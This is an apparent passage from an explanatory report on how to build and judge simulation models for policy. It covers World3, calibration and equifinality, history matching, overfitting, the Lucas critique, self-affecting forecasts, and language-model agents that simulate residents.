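| Standard run | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Rapid technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough to count. The two leading scenarios barely differ before 2020, so the data can't be used to tell them apart, even though only one ends in collapse. Herrington warns that a few more years of data could change the ranking.

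A model can closely match the level of a variable and still get its direction wrong. All four scenarios came within 15% of the actual level of food per person, but in all of them it was already falling over the last five years of the comparison, while in the real world it was still rising. Herrington notes that small movements in a variable exaggerate errors of this kind, but a model meant to show a turning point should get the direction right.

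Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted 35 of World3's parameters to match recent data, which cut the overall error by 18%. Their version still shows a collapse between 2024 and 2030 because resources run short, and pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run. But fitting parameters to data can hide a fault in the model's structure, and one of the adjusted values would put 102% of working-age people in the labour force. The researchers also report that every variation they tried gave an overshoot and collapse. Since they never changed the equations, we can learn little from this about the world outside the model.

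Part of the period that Nebel and his co-authors gave has already passed. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a blog post written about two years after the recalibration, compared vehicle production with the recalibration's curve for industrial output and found no sign of the expected slump. Vehicle production is only one industry, though, and Nebel and his co-authors say that nobody should rely on the timing of the peak.

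The resource table above shows why matching the record so far is only weak evidence for a model. In its first two rows, use grows by 4% a year, and the two histories are identical for 60 years. An analyst in year 50 could match either model to the record perfectly and still not know whether the resource will run out in 10 years or in 26. To tell the models apart, the analyst needs evidence that differs between them before the turning point, such as a survey of what remains underground or the share of capital that mining uses. Nebel and colleagues point to one such measure, the energy that oil producers obtain for each unit of energy they use, which has been declining.

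Waiting for the peak won't fully test the model either. The MIT team wrote that World3 is valid only until growth ends, because people would then change how they behave, and Nebel and his co-authors agree. The steep fall that World3 is best known for comes after that point, where the MIT team tells readers not to trust the graph.

### Where to draw the boundary

Every model has a boundary. The computer calculates the quantities inside it, the modeller supplies some of those outside it as inputs, and the rest are left out. World3 calculates population and capital but takes technology as an input. It leaves out wars, epidemics and national borders, and it assumes attitudes to family size and spending follow their historical patterns.

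DICE has almost the opposite boundary. Population is an input, so warming can't reduce it. Growth comes largely from another input, productivity, whereas growth in World3 depends on a shrinking stock of resources. When one model shows collapse and the other shows continued growth, much of the difference comes from what each modeller chose to calculate, though someone comparing the results may think the modellers disagree about the evidence.

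A model can safely leave out a quantity that would hardly change during the period, or that would affect every option equally. Omissions cause problems when the missing quantity would respond to the problem under study. The price of water matters to the town because it would rise as water became scarce. A commissioner can ask the modeller to list the responses that the model leaves out and say which way each would push the result. The MIT team did a little of this when it said that ignoring wars and epidemics made its runs too optimistic, but it gave no comparable list of the omissions that made them too gloomy, the main one being prices.

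Adding a crude version of the missing loop usually takes less work than arguing about it. The water-price loop took one extra line of arithmetic, and trying it with a fast and a slow response showed that the speed of the response mattered more than the price. If adding the loop hardly changes the answer, the modeller can leave it out and say so.

### Why more detail can make a model worse

*Computation and the Human Predicament*, an article in American Scientist, explains why critics called World3 both too complicated and too simple (Hayes, 2012). Nobody needs a computer to show that exponential growth can't last forever, yet the model also lumps very different resources together. Hayes worked through the model's 150 equations and came away no more confident in its predictions.

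Lumping builds in assumptions that are easy to miss. World3 has a single stock of resources, so plentiful iron makes up for scarce copper and the model can't represent a shortage of one metal. It also has a single world population, so it can't represent a famine in one region while another has a surplus. Modelers could add separate metals and regions, but by 1973 planners had already seen that adding detail could cause problems of its own.

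In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*, published that year, Douglass Lee reviewed the computer models of whole cities that American planners had built, mainly to forecast land use and transport. He concluded that the models had achieved none of their goals and that there was little reason to expect better. He argued that they were built to serve too many purposes at once, and that they needed enormous amounts of data but were too coarse to help with most decisions. They were so complicated that their intended users couldn't understand them, and their equations didn't always do what their builders claimed. He also complained about their cost and about errors from the way computers carried out the calculations. Lee thought that for every purpose people gave for building such a model, there was either a cheaper way to get the information or a more useful question to ask.

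Extra detail can even make the answer less accurate. Suppose the town estimates its indoor water use by multiplying the number of residents by showers per week, minutes per shower and litres per minute. If each of the four figures is typically 10% out, and the errors are independent, the result is typically about 20% out. A meter on the main pipe would give less detail but might be within 5%.

Faster computers have dealt with some of Lee's complaints. Running a model now costs little, and rounding errors are seldom the main worry. Models no longer have to be coarse, as the Austrian model with its 8 million agents shows. But people still have to build and check the programs, which is slow and expensive.

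Modelers still lack some of the data they need, but the shortage has eased, mostly because governments and international agencies collect more. Nebel and his co-authors had far better figures than the 1972 team, but they still had to use carbon dioxide to represent all pollution and an education index to represent all services.

Faster computers help even less with the number of uncertain inputs. *Mind the hubris* (2022) warns that as models grow, their "uncertainty space", the set of all combinations of plausible inputs, grows very rapidly. If each of the 35 parameters in the World3 recalibration had just three plausible values, there would be about 50 million billion combinations. At a million runs a second, trying them all would take nearly 1,600 years. A computer a thousand times faster could cover only six more parameters in the same time. Modellers run only a sample of the combinations,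 but each added parameter still leaves more of them unexplored.

The same paper warns that large models become black boxes and that modellers grow attached to them. The first warning is also Lee's complaint about understanding. Faster computers have probably made that problem worse, because they let people build programs that no one person can follow. Small models have benefited more from the added speed. World3 now runs on free software, so a sceptic can change the resource stock or the pollution delay and see the effect, which in 1972 took a university research group.

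Detail is worth adding to a model where the options differ. If the Las Vegas model described earlier had used a single figure for water use, saving water indoors would have looked as good as saving it outdoors. Splitting the residents by age or income would have required far more data without changing the advice, unless some policy treated those groups differently.

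## Fitting the model to past data

Once a modeller has decided what the model contains, its parameters still need values. Sometimes the modeller can look them up. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) gives the example of a housing model in which sellers lower the asking price of a flat that hasn't sold after two months. Housing records show how large that cut usually is. But no records show how strongly people react when their neighbours move away, or how likely one shopper is to infect another. Modellers set parameters like these by calibration, which means trying different values until the model reproduces past data.

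Strictly speaking, calibration means choosing parameter values that make the model match the data. A value can do this without being true, so calibration differs from estimation, which looks for a parameter's true value.

### How calibration works

The modeller starts by choosing the target data, such as daily infections or the average and variability of unemployment over 20 years. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona think modellers often give this choice too little thought, although it strongly affects which parameters they can estimate precisely. If the only target is average unemployment, a parameter that affects just the timing of recessions could take almost any value and the model would still fit.

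Next, the modeller needs a measure of misfit, a single number for how far a run is from the target. Suppose an epidemic caused 10, 100 and 1,000 cases in three successive weeks. A run that gives 10, 100 and 900 has a total squared error of 10,000. A run that gives 20, 200 and 1,000 has almost the same total, 10,100, although it doubles the cases in the first two weeks. A modeller who cares about the early weeks should compare percentage errors instead.

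Modellers then search for parameter values that fit the past data. If the model is fast and has only one or two uncertain parameters, they can try every point on a grid of values. Otherwise, they try a sample of values, either spread evenly or chosen using the results so far.

Finally, the modeller decides which parameter sets to keep. Some modellers keep only the set with the lowest misfit. Others keep every set whose misfit is below a threshold, a method called approximate Bayesian computation, and use the range of those sets to show what the data leave uncertain. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report that no calibration method was clearly best in a comparison on 41 models. Someone commissioning a model can therefore worry less about which algorithm is used and more about the target data.

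### Two epidemics that look the same for ten days

Suppose a disease starts with 10 cases and spreads at a rate of 0.3 a day, which at first means about 35% more cases each day. Growth slows as the total approaches a ceiling, the number of people who can catch the disease. The modeller doesn't know whether the ceiling is 10,000 or 1,000,000. (With ceiling K, the total after t days is K / (1 + (K/10 − 1) × e^(−0.3t)).)

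| Day | Total cases, ceiling of 10,000 | Total cases, ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 197 | 201 |
| 15 | 827 | 899 |
| 20 | 2,877 | 4,018 |
| 30 | 8,902 | 74,958 |
| Final | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

On day 10 the totals differ by 2%, probably less than the error in any real count of cases. With the growth rate changed slightly, to 0.302, the curve with a ceiling of 10,000 stays within one case of the million-ceiling curve for all ten days. A modeller could therefore fit the data almost perfectly and still be wrong about the final total by a factor of 100.

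A better search wouldn't help, because a ceiling barely slows growth until infections reach a fair share of it. Ten days of case counts therefore provide plenty of information about the growth rate but almost nothing about the ceiling. The fit may still be good enough for ordering next week's test kits, since the curves are only about 9% apart on day 15, but it is no use for deciding whether to build a field hospital.

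### Why more parameters make it worse

Hydrologists call the general problem equifinality, meaning that many sets of parameters fit the data about equally well. Keith Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, traces the word to the study of landforms, where different processes can produce similar landscapes. He brought it into environmental modelling in 1993. He argues that in any reasonably complex model, acceptable fits occur across much of the range of possible parameter values, not only near the best fit.

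Adding a parameter can easily create the problem. Suppose the modeller replaces the growth rate of 0.3 with two numbers, how many people each infected person meets in a day and the chance of infecting each of them. Ten contacts at 3% give 0.3, and so do six contacts at 5%. The modeller can't use case counts to choose between these pairs, or any others with the same product, but the pairs predict different effects from the same policy. If the government limits everyone to six contacts a day, growth falls to 0.18 if people were meeting ten others and stays at 0.3 if they were already meeting six.

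Modellers usually have a good reason for adding parameters, such as representing a process they had left out, but Beven points out that they often collect no new data to set them. In *How much complexity is warranted in a rainfall-runoff model?*, Jakeman and Hornberger (1993) found that records of rainfall and river flow support only very simple models. Once they had adjusted the rainfall for losses, a four-parameter model that divides the flow into a quick part and a slow part worked well for every catchment they studied.

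Even four parameters can be too many for the data available. Srikrishnan and Keller (2018) found that a small increase in a model's complexity can greatly increase the data needed to calibrate it. They simulated residents abandoning their homes beside a river that floods. They generated artificial records from the model, so they knew the correct parameters, and then tried to recover them. When residents responded only to floods, the model had three parameters, and small data sets were enough to estimate them. With a fourth parameter, for how strongly residents respond to empty houses nearby, even 50 years of records from 25 houses were not enough, because a weaker response to floods could offset a stronger response to empty houses. Observing more houses generally helped more than observing them for longer. When the researchers used only the yearly total of empty houses, they learned almost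 nothing about some of the key parameters.

The version with three parameters was easier to calibrate, but it wrongly left out residents' response to their neighbours, which had shaped the artificial records. Calibration partly hid this error by exaggerating the residents' response to floods, and the model then overestimated the number of abandoned houses in later years.

Beven describes similar compensation in river models, which often simulate too little flow when rain returns after a long dry spell. A modeller can correct this by assuming more rain fell than the gauges recorded. That may leave too much water in the simulated soil, which the modeller can offset by assuming less rain in later storms. The simulated flow then matches the measured flow, although both corrections may be wrong.

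### Fitting several patterns at once

One remedy is to require the model to reproduce several different facts with the same parameters. Ecologists developed this into pattern-oriented modelling, and *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (McCulloch, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a way of both calibrating and designing a model. The modeller collects patterns at different scales, such as the behaviour of individuals and the trend for a whole region, and removes or changes any part of the model that isn't needed to reproduce any of the patterns.

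In the epidemic, a survey asking people how many others they meet would distinguish between ten contacts and six. Blood tests showing how many people are already immune would help estimate the ceiling. Both add information that the case counts lack.

An extra pattern helps to estimate a parameter only if the pattern depends on that parameter. McCulloch and colleagues calibrated a model of territorial birds to three patterns: the average number of birds, how much that number varied, and how many territories lacked a dominant bird. This narrowed the estimated chance of surviving a search for new territory from 95–100% to about 96–99%, but the chance that a bird goes searching at all could still be anything from 0 to 50%. Beven reports a similar problem in hydrology, where measurements from more places within a catchment have done little to reduce equifinality.

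### Ruling out bad settings

History matching rules out bad parameter settings rather than searching for the best one. The modeller scores each setting by dividing the gap between the simulated and observed values by the uncertainty in the comparison, which combines measurement error, chance variation between runs and the known imperfection of the model. Modellers usually reject a setting that scores above 3. If there are several observed values to match, they use the setting's highest score.

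Suppose health officials have counted 200 cases by day 10, with a standard error of 15. Chance typically moves the model's result by 12, and the modeller allows 16 for the model's faults. The combined uncertainty is √(15² + 12² + 16²) = 25, so the modeller rejects any setting that gives fewer than 125 cases or more than 275. This eliminates growth rates of 0.25 and 0.35 under either ceiling. At a rate of 0.3, neither ceiling is ruled out, as expected this early.

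The modeller then tries new settings within the remaining region, and repeats the process until the region stops shrinking. Statisticians call the settings that are left "non-implausible" or "not ruled out yet". *Using history matching for prior choice* (2016) explains that they avoid "plausible" because these settings have only not been rejected so far.

McCulloch and colleagues applied the method to a simulation of Scottish cattle farms from 2000 to 2012, a period when medium-sized farms were disappearing. The model had a switch for each of four possible influences on a farmer's decision to expand or shrink: having a successor, treating the farm as a secondary source of income, moving into tourism, and being able to hire a professional manager. The different combinations of switch settings gave 16 versions of the model. The researchers ran each one 100 times and compared the results with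 yearly counts of small, medium and large farms.

The first round of history matching left seven versions of the model, and the second left four. All four included successors and secondary income, which settled two of the four undecided parameters. The versions differed only in whether they included tourism, hired managers, both or neither. A further comparison favoured the versions with hired managers but didn't settle whether to include tourism. If the researchers had kept only the best-fitting version, which had hired managers and no tourism, they might have concluded that tourism didn't matter.

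These results depend on how much error the researchers allowed. They based the allowance for the model's faults on the errors of the versions they were testing, so a version could pass by doing about as well as the others, even if none was very good. Beven prefers to set the limits in advance, so all the versions could fail. In one river study, every set of parameters failed 10 of the 13 limits. Researchers modelling algae in a Dutch lake had to widen their limits by half before any run of their simplest model passed. Beven thinks modellers may learn more from such failures than from another acceptable fit, because the failures point to a fault in the data or the model's structure.

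### Fast stand-ins for slow models

Even ruling out settings takes many runs, and large models are slow. Covasim, an agent-based model of Covid that more than a dozen countries have used, takes about 30 seconds per run. Its developers originally calibrated four parameters for the Seattle area with over 100,000 runs, or nearly 35 days of computing. Trying every combination of 40 values per parameter would take 2,560,000 runs, or about two and a half years.

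An emulator is a statistical approximation of a slow model. The modeller runs the full model at a modest number of settings, and the emulator estimates what the model would produce at others. A common type, the Gaussian process, also gives a margin of error, which is generally wider for settings far from those already run.

In *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025) first ran Covasim 25 times at each of 50 combinations of four parameters. Their emulators then evaluated all 2,560,000 combinations in minutes. After four rounds of history matching, 21,114 combinations (0.82%) remained. The whole study took 5,300 Covasim runs. The number of parameters stayed at four, and the remaining combinations still included different pairings of the infection risk per contact with the effect of restrictions at work and in the community.

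The 0.82% figure would have been higher if the rules for rejecting combinations had been less strict. O'Gara and colleagues assumed that neither the model nor the case data had any error, and they lowered the rejection threshold from 3 to 2.5 partway through.

They also ran the recalibrated model past spring 2020, the period they had used for history matching. Infections jumped when the stay-at-home order ended, then diagnoses fell quickly, and the original calibration seemed to follow the real data more closely. Both calibrations still suggested that a large expansion of testing and contact tracing would have greatly reduced the spread. That conclusion deserves more confidence than either calibration's curve, although both calibrations rely on Covasim's structure.

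Emulators add errors of their own. *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) warns that a setting may be kept because it fits well or only because the emulator is still uncertain about it. Running the full model at that setting will show which. But the emulator also reproduces the full model's faults, and more runs of the full model won't reveal those.

### Overfitting

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit the random variation in its data along with the underlying pattern. This is called overfitting. Suppose a town used 100, 103, 103, 107 and 107 units of water in five successive years. The best-fitting straight line, which has two adjustable parameters, misses the data by up to 1.2 units and predicts about 109 for next year. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has five, passes exactly through all five points but predicts 80 for next year and −12 for the year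 after.

The absurd curve is the better model if we judge only by fit to the five years. This is why the data used to fit a model can't also test it. The search picked those parameters because they gave a low misfit, so the low misfit mainly shows that the search worked. A test needs data that wasn't used in the fitting, such as data from later years.

An improvement in fit can shrink when a model is tested on new runs or later years. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) calibrated a simulation of the US economy to the years 2015 to 2019, trying about 500 settings with three random runs each. The best setting reduced the misfit by 45% compared with their starting values. On five new random runs of the same years, the reduction was only 33%, so some of the original gain came from luck in the three runs. For 2020 to 2025, the reduction was 17%, and the model missed the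 economic contraction of 2020. Overfitting probably doesn't explain all of that last drop, because the model could not have predicted the pandemic from data up to 2019.

Comparing several calibrated models doesn't solve this problem. Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Models as Economic Guides* argues that climate models share approximations and are tuned to the same historical observations, so they probably share errors too. Their agreement about the past isn't an independent check, because their builders had already used that data.

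## Allowing for people who react to the policy and to the forecast

Calibration fits a model to how people behaved in the past. Even a well-fitted model can be wrong if people change their behaviour in response to a new policy or to the model's own forecast.

### When a new policy changes behaviour

When Robert Lucas published *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976, economists advised governments using large statistical models. They fitted equations for household spending and business investment to past data, then ran them forward under different policies. Lucas's objection, now called the Lucas critique, was that these equations summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so the old equations may no longer hold.

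One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how such tax changes affect investment, using a method that treated every change as permanent. But a government that wants to fight a recession needs firms to see the credit as temporary, so that they hurry to buy before it ends.

Lucas used an interest rate of 14% and assumed that machines lose 15% of their value each year. Without a tax credit, a firm that buys a $100 machine and sells it a year later pays $114 including interest and gets $85 back, so a year's use costs $29. A 10% credit from the government would take $10 off the firm's tax bill.

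| What firms expect | Purchase with interest | Resale after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, now or later | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| Credit this year only | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |
| No credit now, one chance in five of one next year | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |

A permanent credit saves the firm only $2.90, because it also lowers the resale price (second-hand buyers could get the credit on a new machine instead). If credits last one year and then disappear for five years on average, introducing one cuts the cost from $30.70 to $17.60, a saving of $13.10. In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to the saving, so the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method would predict. If firms expect a credit in alternate years, the effect is about seven times the prediction.

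These ratios come from theory, and Lucas conceded that they would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust. He also doubted that anyone could work out the effect of the actual 1962 credit, because it was new and nobody knew how long firms had expected it to last.

Lucas's best-known target was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. The main models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued instead that the pattern arises because a firm that sees its own price rise can't immediately tell whether customers want more of its product or all prices are rising, so it produces more. If inflation has averaged 2% and jumps to 5%, output rises. If inflation stays at 5%, firms come to expect it and output returns to normal. Data from the years of 2% inflation would show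 a reliable trade-off, but it would disappear once a government tried to exploit it. Keynesian economists questioned whether changed expectations really explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

Lucas praised these models' record in short-term forecasting, and pointed out that forecasters kept it good by repeatedly adjusting the equations to recent errors. Those adjustments help predict the next quarter but do little to predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried, so a good forecasting record is weak evidence that a model can compare policies.

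Simulating individuals doesn't avoid the problem. In the Austrian software described earlier, households and firms predict the future from the recent past. Agents that predict this way won't react to a tax rise announced two years ahead until it takes effect, whereas real households might start saving at once.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose a disease would cause 1,000 cases in a town if nobody were warned, and people prevent one case for every two that officials forecast. If officials forecast 1,000 cases, people prevent 500, so 500 occur. If officials then correct the forecast to 500, people take less care and prevent only 250, so 750 occur.

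| Forecast published | Cases prevented | Cases that occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 | 250 | 750 |
| 750 | 375 | 625 |
| 667 | 333 | 667 |

Only a forecast of about 667 comes true. (A forecast of F leads to 1,000 − F/2 cases. Setting this equal to F gives F = 1,000/1.5.)

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reactions like this make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. *Reflexive Prediction*, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's later reply to one of their critics, describes the reasoning behind this view. The forecaster adjusts the forecast for people's reaction, people react to the new forecast, and so on forever. But the table shows that a correct forecast can exist even if each correction misses it. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this for a broad class of cases in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon published a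 similar proof about election polls the same year.

The idea behind the proof is easy to see with a single number, such as a case count that must lie between 0 and 1,000. If officials forecast 0, the outcome can't be below the forecast, and if they forecast 1,000, it can't be above it. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 1,000, the outcome goes from at or above the forecast to at or below it. If the outcome never jumps, the two must be equal at some point. For several quantities, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to more dimensions.

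The proof assumes that the outcome stays within limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. A government can easily break the second condition. Suppose it orders a lockdown whenever the forecast exceeds 600 cases, a lockdown cuts cases from 1,000 to 300, and people otherwise ignore the forecast. Any forecast up to 600 then leads to 1,000 cases and any higher one leads to 300, so no forecast comes true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that some otherwise well-behaved model economies also have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

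Even when a correct forecast exists, officials may not be able to find it. They need to know what would happen without a warning and how people will react to one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the reaction depends partly on how far people believe the forecast. If only half the town believes it, each forecast case prevents a quarter of a case and the correct forecast is 800. Officials who published 667 would see 833 cases. Trial and error may not help either. If each forecast case prevented one and a half cases, the correct forecast would be 400, but officials who started at 1,000 and kept publishing the latest outcome would alternate between forecasts of 1,000 and 0.

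People's reactions to a forecast can prove it wrong or make it come true. Palacio-Vera contrasts traffic jams, where drivers avoid the road they expect others to take, with bank runs, where depositors withdraw money because they expect others to. A widely believed forecast of a bank run can therefore come true even if the bank would otherwise have been safe.

### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and co-authors described the problem in machine-learning terms and called it performative prediction. In ordinary machine learning, a program learns from data that its predictions don't affect, but in their framework the data depend on which predictor people are using. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a credit-scoring model that eventually stops working because customers change their finances to get a better score.

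A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would have smaller errors on the data that results from using it, as with the forecast of 667. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest errors when each predictor is judged on the data that results from its own use. A stable predictor can be far from optimal. Suppose a lender charges a group of borrowers more when it predicts more defaults, and the charges make the default rate match the prediction. Predictions of 10% and 50% are then both stable, but the 50% prediction gives the lender no idea which borrowers will default and has the largest average squared error of any rate it could choose. Predictions of 0% and 100% would both be perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone gives the lender no reason to prefer the one in which nobody defaults.

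In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even if the outcome jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The method sometimes chooses the forecast at random. In the lockdown example, officials could publish 600 in 43% of outbreaks and 601 in the rest. The average forecast and the average outcome would both be about 600, but every forecast would miss by 300 or more. Perdomo warns that predictions can match outcomes on average and still be poor. The method also learns from many rounds of predictions and outcomes, which a lender has but a government facing one pandemic doesn't.

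*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should stay continuously engaged with the systems they use rather than look for an equilibrium. That seems right for public warnings, because people's trust in the forecaster changes with each one.

### Judging a warning that people heeded

In an epidemic, people who change their behaviour also change how the disease spreads. Weather forecasters don't face this difficulty. "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway," the epidemiologist Alessandro Vespignani says in an article from Northeastern University (2025).

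In 2020 Imperial College London used the CovidSim model to project that millions would die without social distancing. Record and Pershing (2020) observe in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* that the US and UK took significant national action only after this projection, when the epidemic was also plainly spreading. The real epidemic then departed from the projection. Because people didn't behave as assumed, a far lower death toll doesn't show whether the projection was right or wrong.

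Modellers can also excuse a bad model by saying that people listened to the forecast. In the town, 500 cases after a forecast of 1,000 could mean that people prevented half the outbreak, or that the forecast was twice as high as it should have been and nobody changed their behaviour. To tell these apart, a reviewer needs evidence about behaviour from outside the model, such as a survey of how many people residents met. If contacts fell, the modeller can rerun the original model with the measured contacts, changing nothing else, and see whether it now gives about 500 cases. This check works even if people stayed at home because they saw their neighbours fall ill rather than because of the forecast. It is much more convincing if the modeller wrote down the assumed behaviour before publishing.

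The most accurate forecast may not prevent the most cases. A forecast of 667 cases leads to 667 cases, while a forecast of 1,000 leads to 500. Record and Pershing found the same pattern in a simulated epidemic where people reduced their contacts in response to the forecast peak. When people reacted quickly, exaggerated forecasts lowered the peak more than accurate ones, and forecasts that were too low raised it. This follows from their assumption that people take more care when the forecast is worse. They ask whether a forecaster should exaggerate, and note that the question gets harder when trust builds over a series of forecasts. Residents who learn that officials inflate forecasts may ignore the next warning.

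### Allowing for the reaction

One solution is to make conditional forecasts, one for each possible response. In the lockdown example, officials can forecast 1,000 cases without a lockdown and 300 with one, and both forecasts are correct whatever the government decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a similar Covid example, in which no single forecast can be right but a conditional one can. Conditional forecasts work here only if they affect cases solely through the lockdown decision. If a headline about 1,000 cases scares people into staying at home without a lockdown, the first forecast is wrong again. Officials can also check only the forecast for the option the government chooses.

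The other solution is to put the reaction into the model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats publishing a forecast as an intervention with its own effect on the outcome. Estimating that effect requires data on how people responded to earlier forecasts, and epidemic modellers seldom have such data. They usually model how people react to the disease instead, by letting transmission fall as deaths rise.

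The best evidence that allowing for people's reactions improves forecasts comes from predictions of US Covid deaths. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) compared 490,210 forecasts that 61 models made between April 2020 and March 2021. They could identify only one model that simulated the response to rising deaths, which it did by switching restrictions on when projected deaths passed 8 per million people a day. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* also identifies only one such model.

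Rahmandad and colleagues then built a simple model in which transmission falls as people perceive a higher risk of death. They tested it on forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead, using only the data available at each forecast date. It beat the median of all the models' forecasts and ranked second beyond five weeks. Without the behavioural response, it did worse than the median and most of the individual models. They built the model after the fact, though, and admit that hindsight probably helped.

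People's response to risk also helps explain why a forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level was more accurate than many of the 61 models. People take more care when deaths rise and less when they fall, so each infected person tends to infect about one other, and deaths change slowly.

A newer comparison, *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026), fitted four models to the first wave in 20 US locations. One kept transmission constant, and in the other three transmission fell as deaths rose. Each of these three fitted better than the constant model in at least 18 locations. The constant model also estimated that the disease was less contagious but infected more people in total, because it used one moderate transmission rate for the whole wave. That rate was too low for the start, before people reacted, and too high for later. The model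 made the same errors on artificial data, for which the researchers knew the true values. A government using it could therefore do too little early on and then plan for too many infections. However, the study tested how well the models fitted past data, not how well they forecast.

It is less clear how best to represent the reaction. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested three methods on four-week forecasts in nine places, including London, Bogotá and Jakarta. One used phone data on people's movements, and two calculated the reaction from reported deaths. The best model overall, which moved people into a cautious group as deaths rose, had a typical error score 0.64 times that of a forecast repeating the latest value. The ratio was 0.67 for the movement-data model and 0.83 for the third. Movement data are harder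 to use in forecasting because future figures aren't available, so the researchers assumed that movement would stay at its latest level.

*Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* describes forecasts for the Austin area of Texas. Movement data made the forecasts more precise around surges, although simpler models had similar overall scores.

Gozzi and colleagues also found equifinality. Their three methods can fit past deaths similarly well, but in Santiago the model that used movement data estimated that each early case infected 4.2 others, while the other two estimated fewer than 2.

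There is much less evidence about how accurate economic models are. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, presents a way to follow Lucas's advice and let expectations adjust to each policy. It simulates different constant rates of money growth in versions of two existing US models, but simulations alone do not show that the method predicts better. Testing such a method is difficult because governments rarely adopt new policy rules, whereas Covid forecasters could check their results every week. The method also assumes that people make the best possible use of their information. A commissioner who doubts this can ask for a second set of runs in which people learn about the policy only from experience, and see whether the same policy still performs best.

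## Simulating people with language models

Language-model agents may avoid the Lucas critique, because they don't follow fixed rules fitted to past behaviour. A modeller can describe a policy that has never existed and see how each agent responds. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) make this argument in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, though they accept that such agents are imperfect approximations of people.

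### How such a simulation works

The approach became well known through *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and co-authors put 25 characters in a simulated village called Smallville. The characters remembered what happened to them, drew conclusions from their memories and planned their days. The researchers asked 100 people to compare how believable a character's interview answers were under different versions of the program. Believability is a much easier test than accuracy, because a character in a novel can also be believable.

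Newer simulations have most of the same parts. To simulate the ban on watering lawns from the first section, a modeller gives each resident a profile based on survey answers, an interview or census figures. The program records each resident's recent actions and the conditions they all share, such as the news and the reservoir level. In each round, the language model receives a resident's profile, recent actions and the shared conditions, and chooses an action, such as watering the lawn or reporting a neighbour. The program then updates the shared conditions and adds up everyone's water use.

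Some modellers save time by having a language model write the profiles too. Ang Li and co-authors (2025) warn about this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. In their simulations of US elections and opinion surveys, the results shifted to the political left as the language model wrote more of each profile.

The modeller also has to decide who acts when, and this can change the outcome. Suppose ten neighbours will each ignore the ban if no more than three others are doing so, because a street full of sprinklers would attract an inspector. If they decide one at a time, the first four water their lawns, the other six don't, and nobody wants to change. If they all decide at the same time each day, all ten water on the first day because no sprinklers are on yet. On the second day all ten stop, because each saw nine others watering the day before, and they keep alternating between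 ten sprinklers and none.

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of households moving between 781 census tracts in Chicago. In one round, the program adds two transit stations to a tract and releases news, some of it to only one district. Each household sees only the news addressed to it, and the language model decides whether it stays or moves. One household moves because the new area is safer, although fewer of its neighbours there belong to its own group. In that round, 93 households want to move. The program carries out 37 of the moves at the same time, then recalculates each tract's racial make-up and a segregation index for the city.

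To compare policies, SocioVerse2 copies a run up to a chosen round and continues it once with the policy and once without. Both versions have the same history until then, so any later difference comes from the policy or from random variation in the language model's answers. Anyone commissioning such a comparison should therefore ask for several runs of each version.

### How closely agents match real people

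In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built agents to imitate 1,052 American adults. Each person spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. They then completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. The researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper) information about one person at a time and asked it to answer as that person.

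Their main measure of accuracy was the share of questions on which the agent chose the same answer as the person. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the researchers removed those that overlapped substantively with the interview. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the participants answered the questions again two weeks later.

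| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Agent given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Agent given a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Agent given answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
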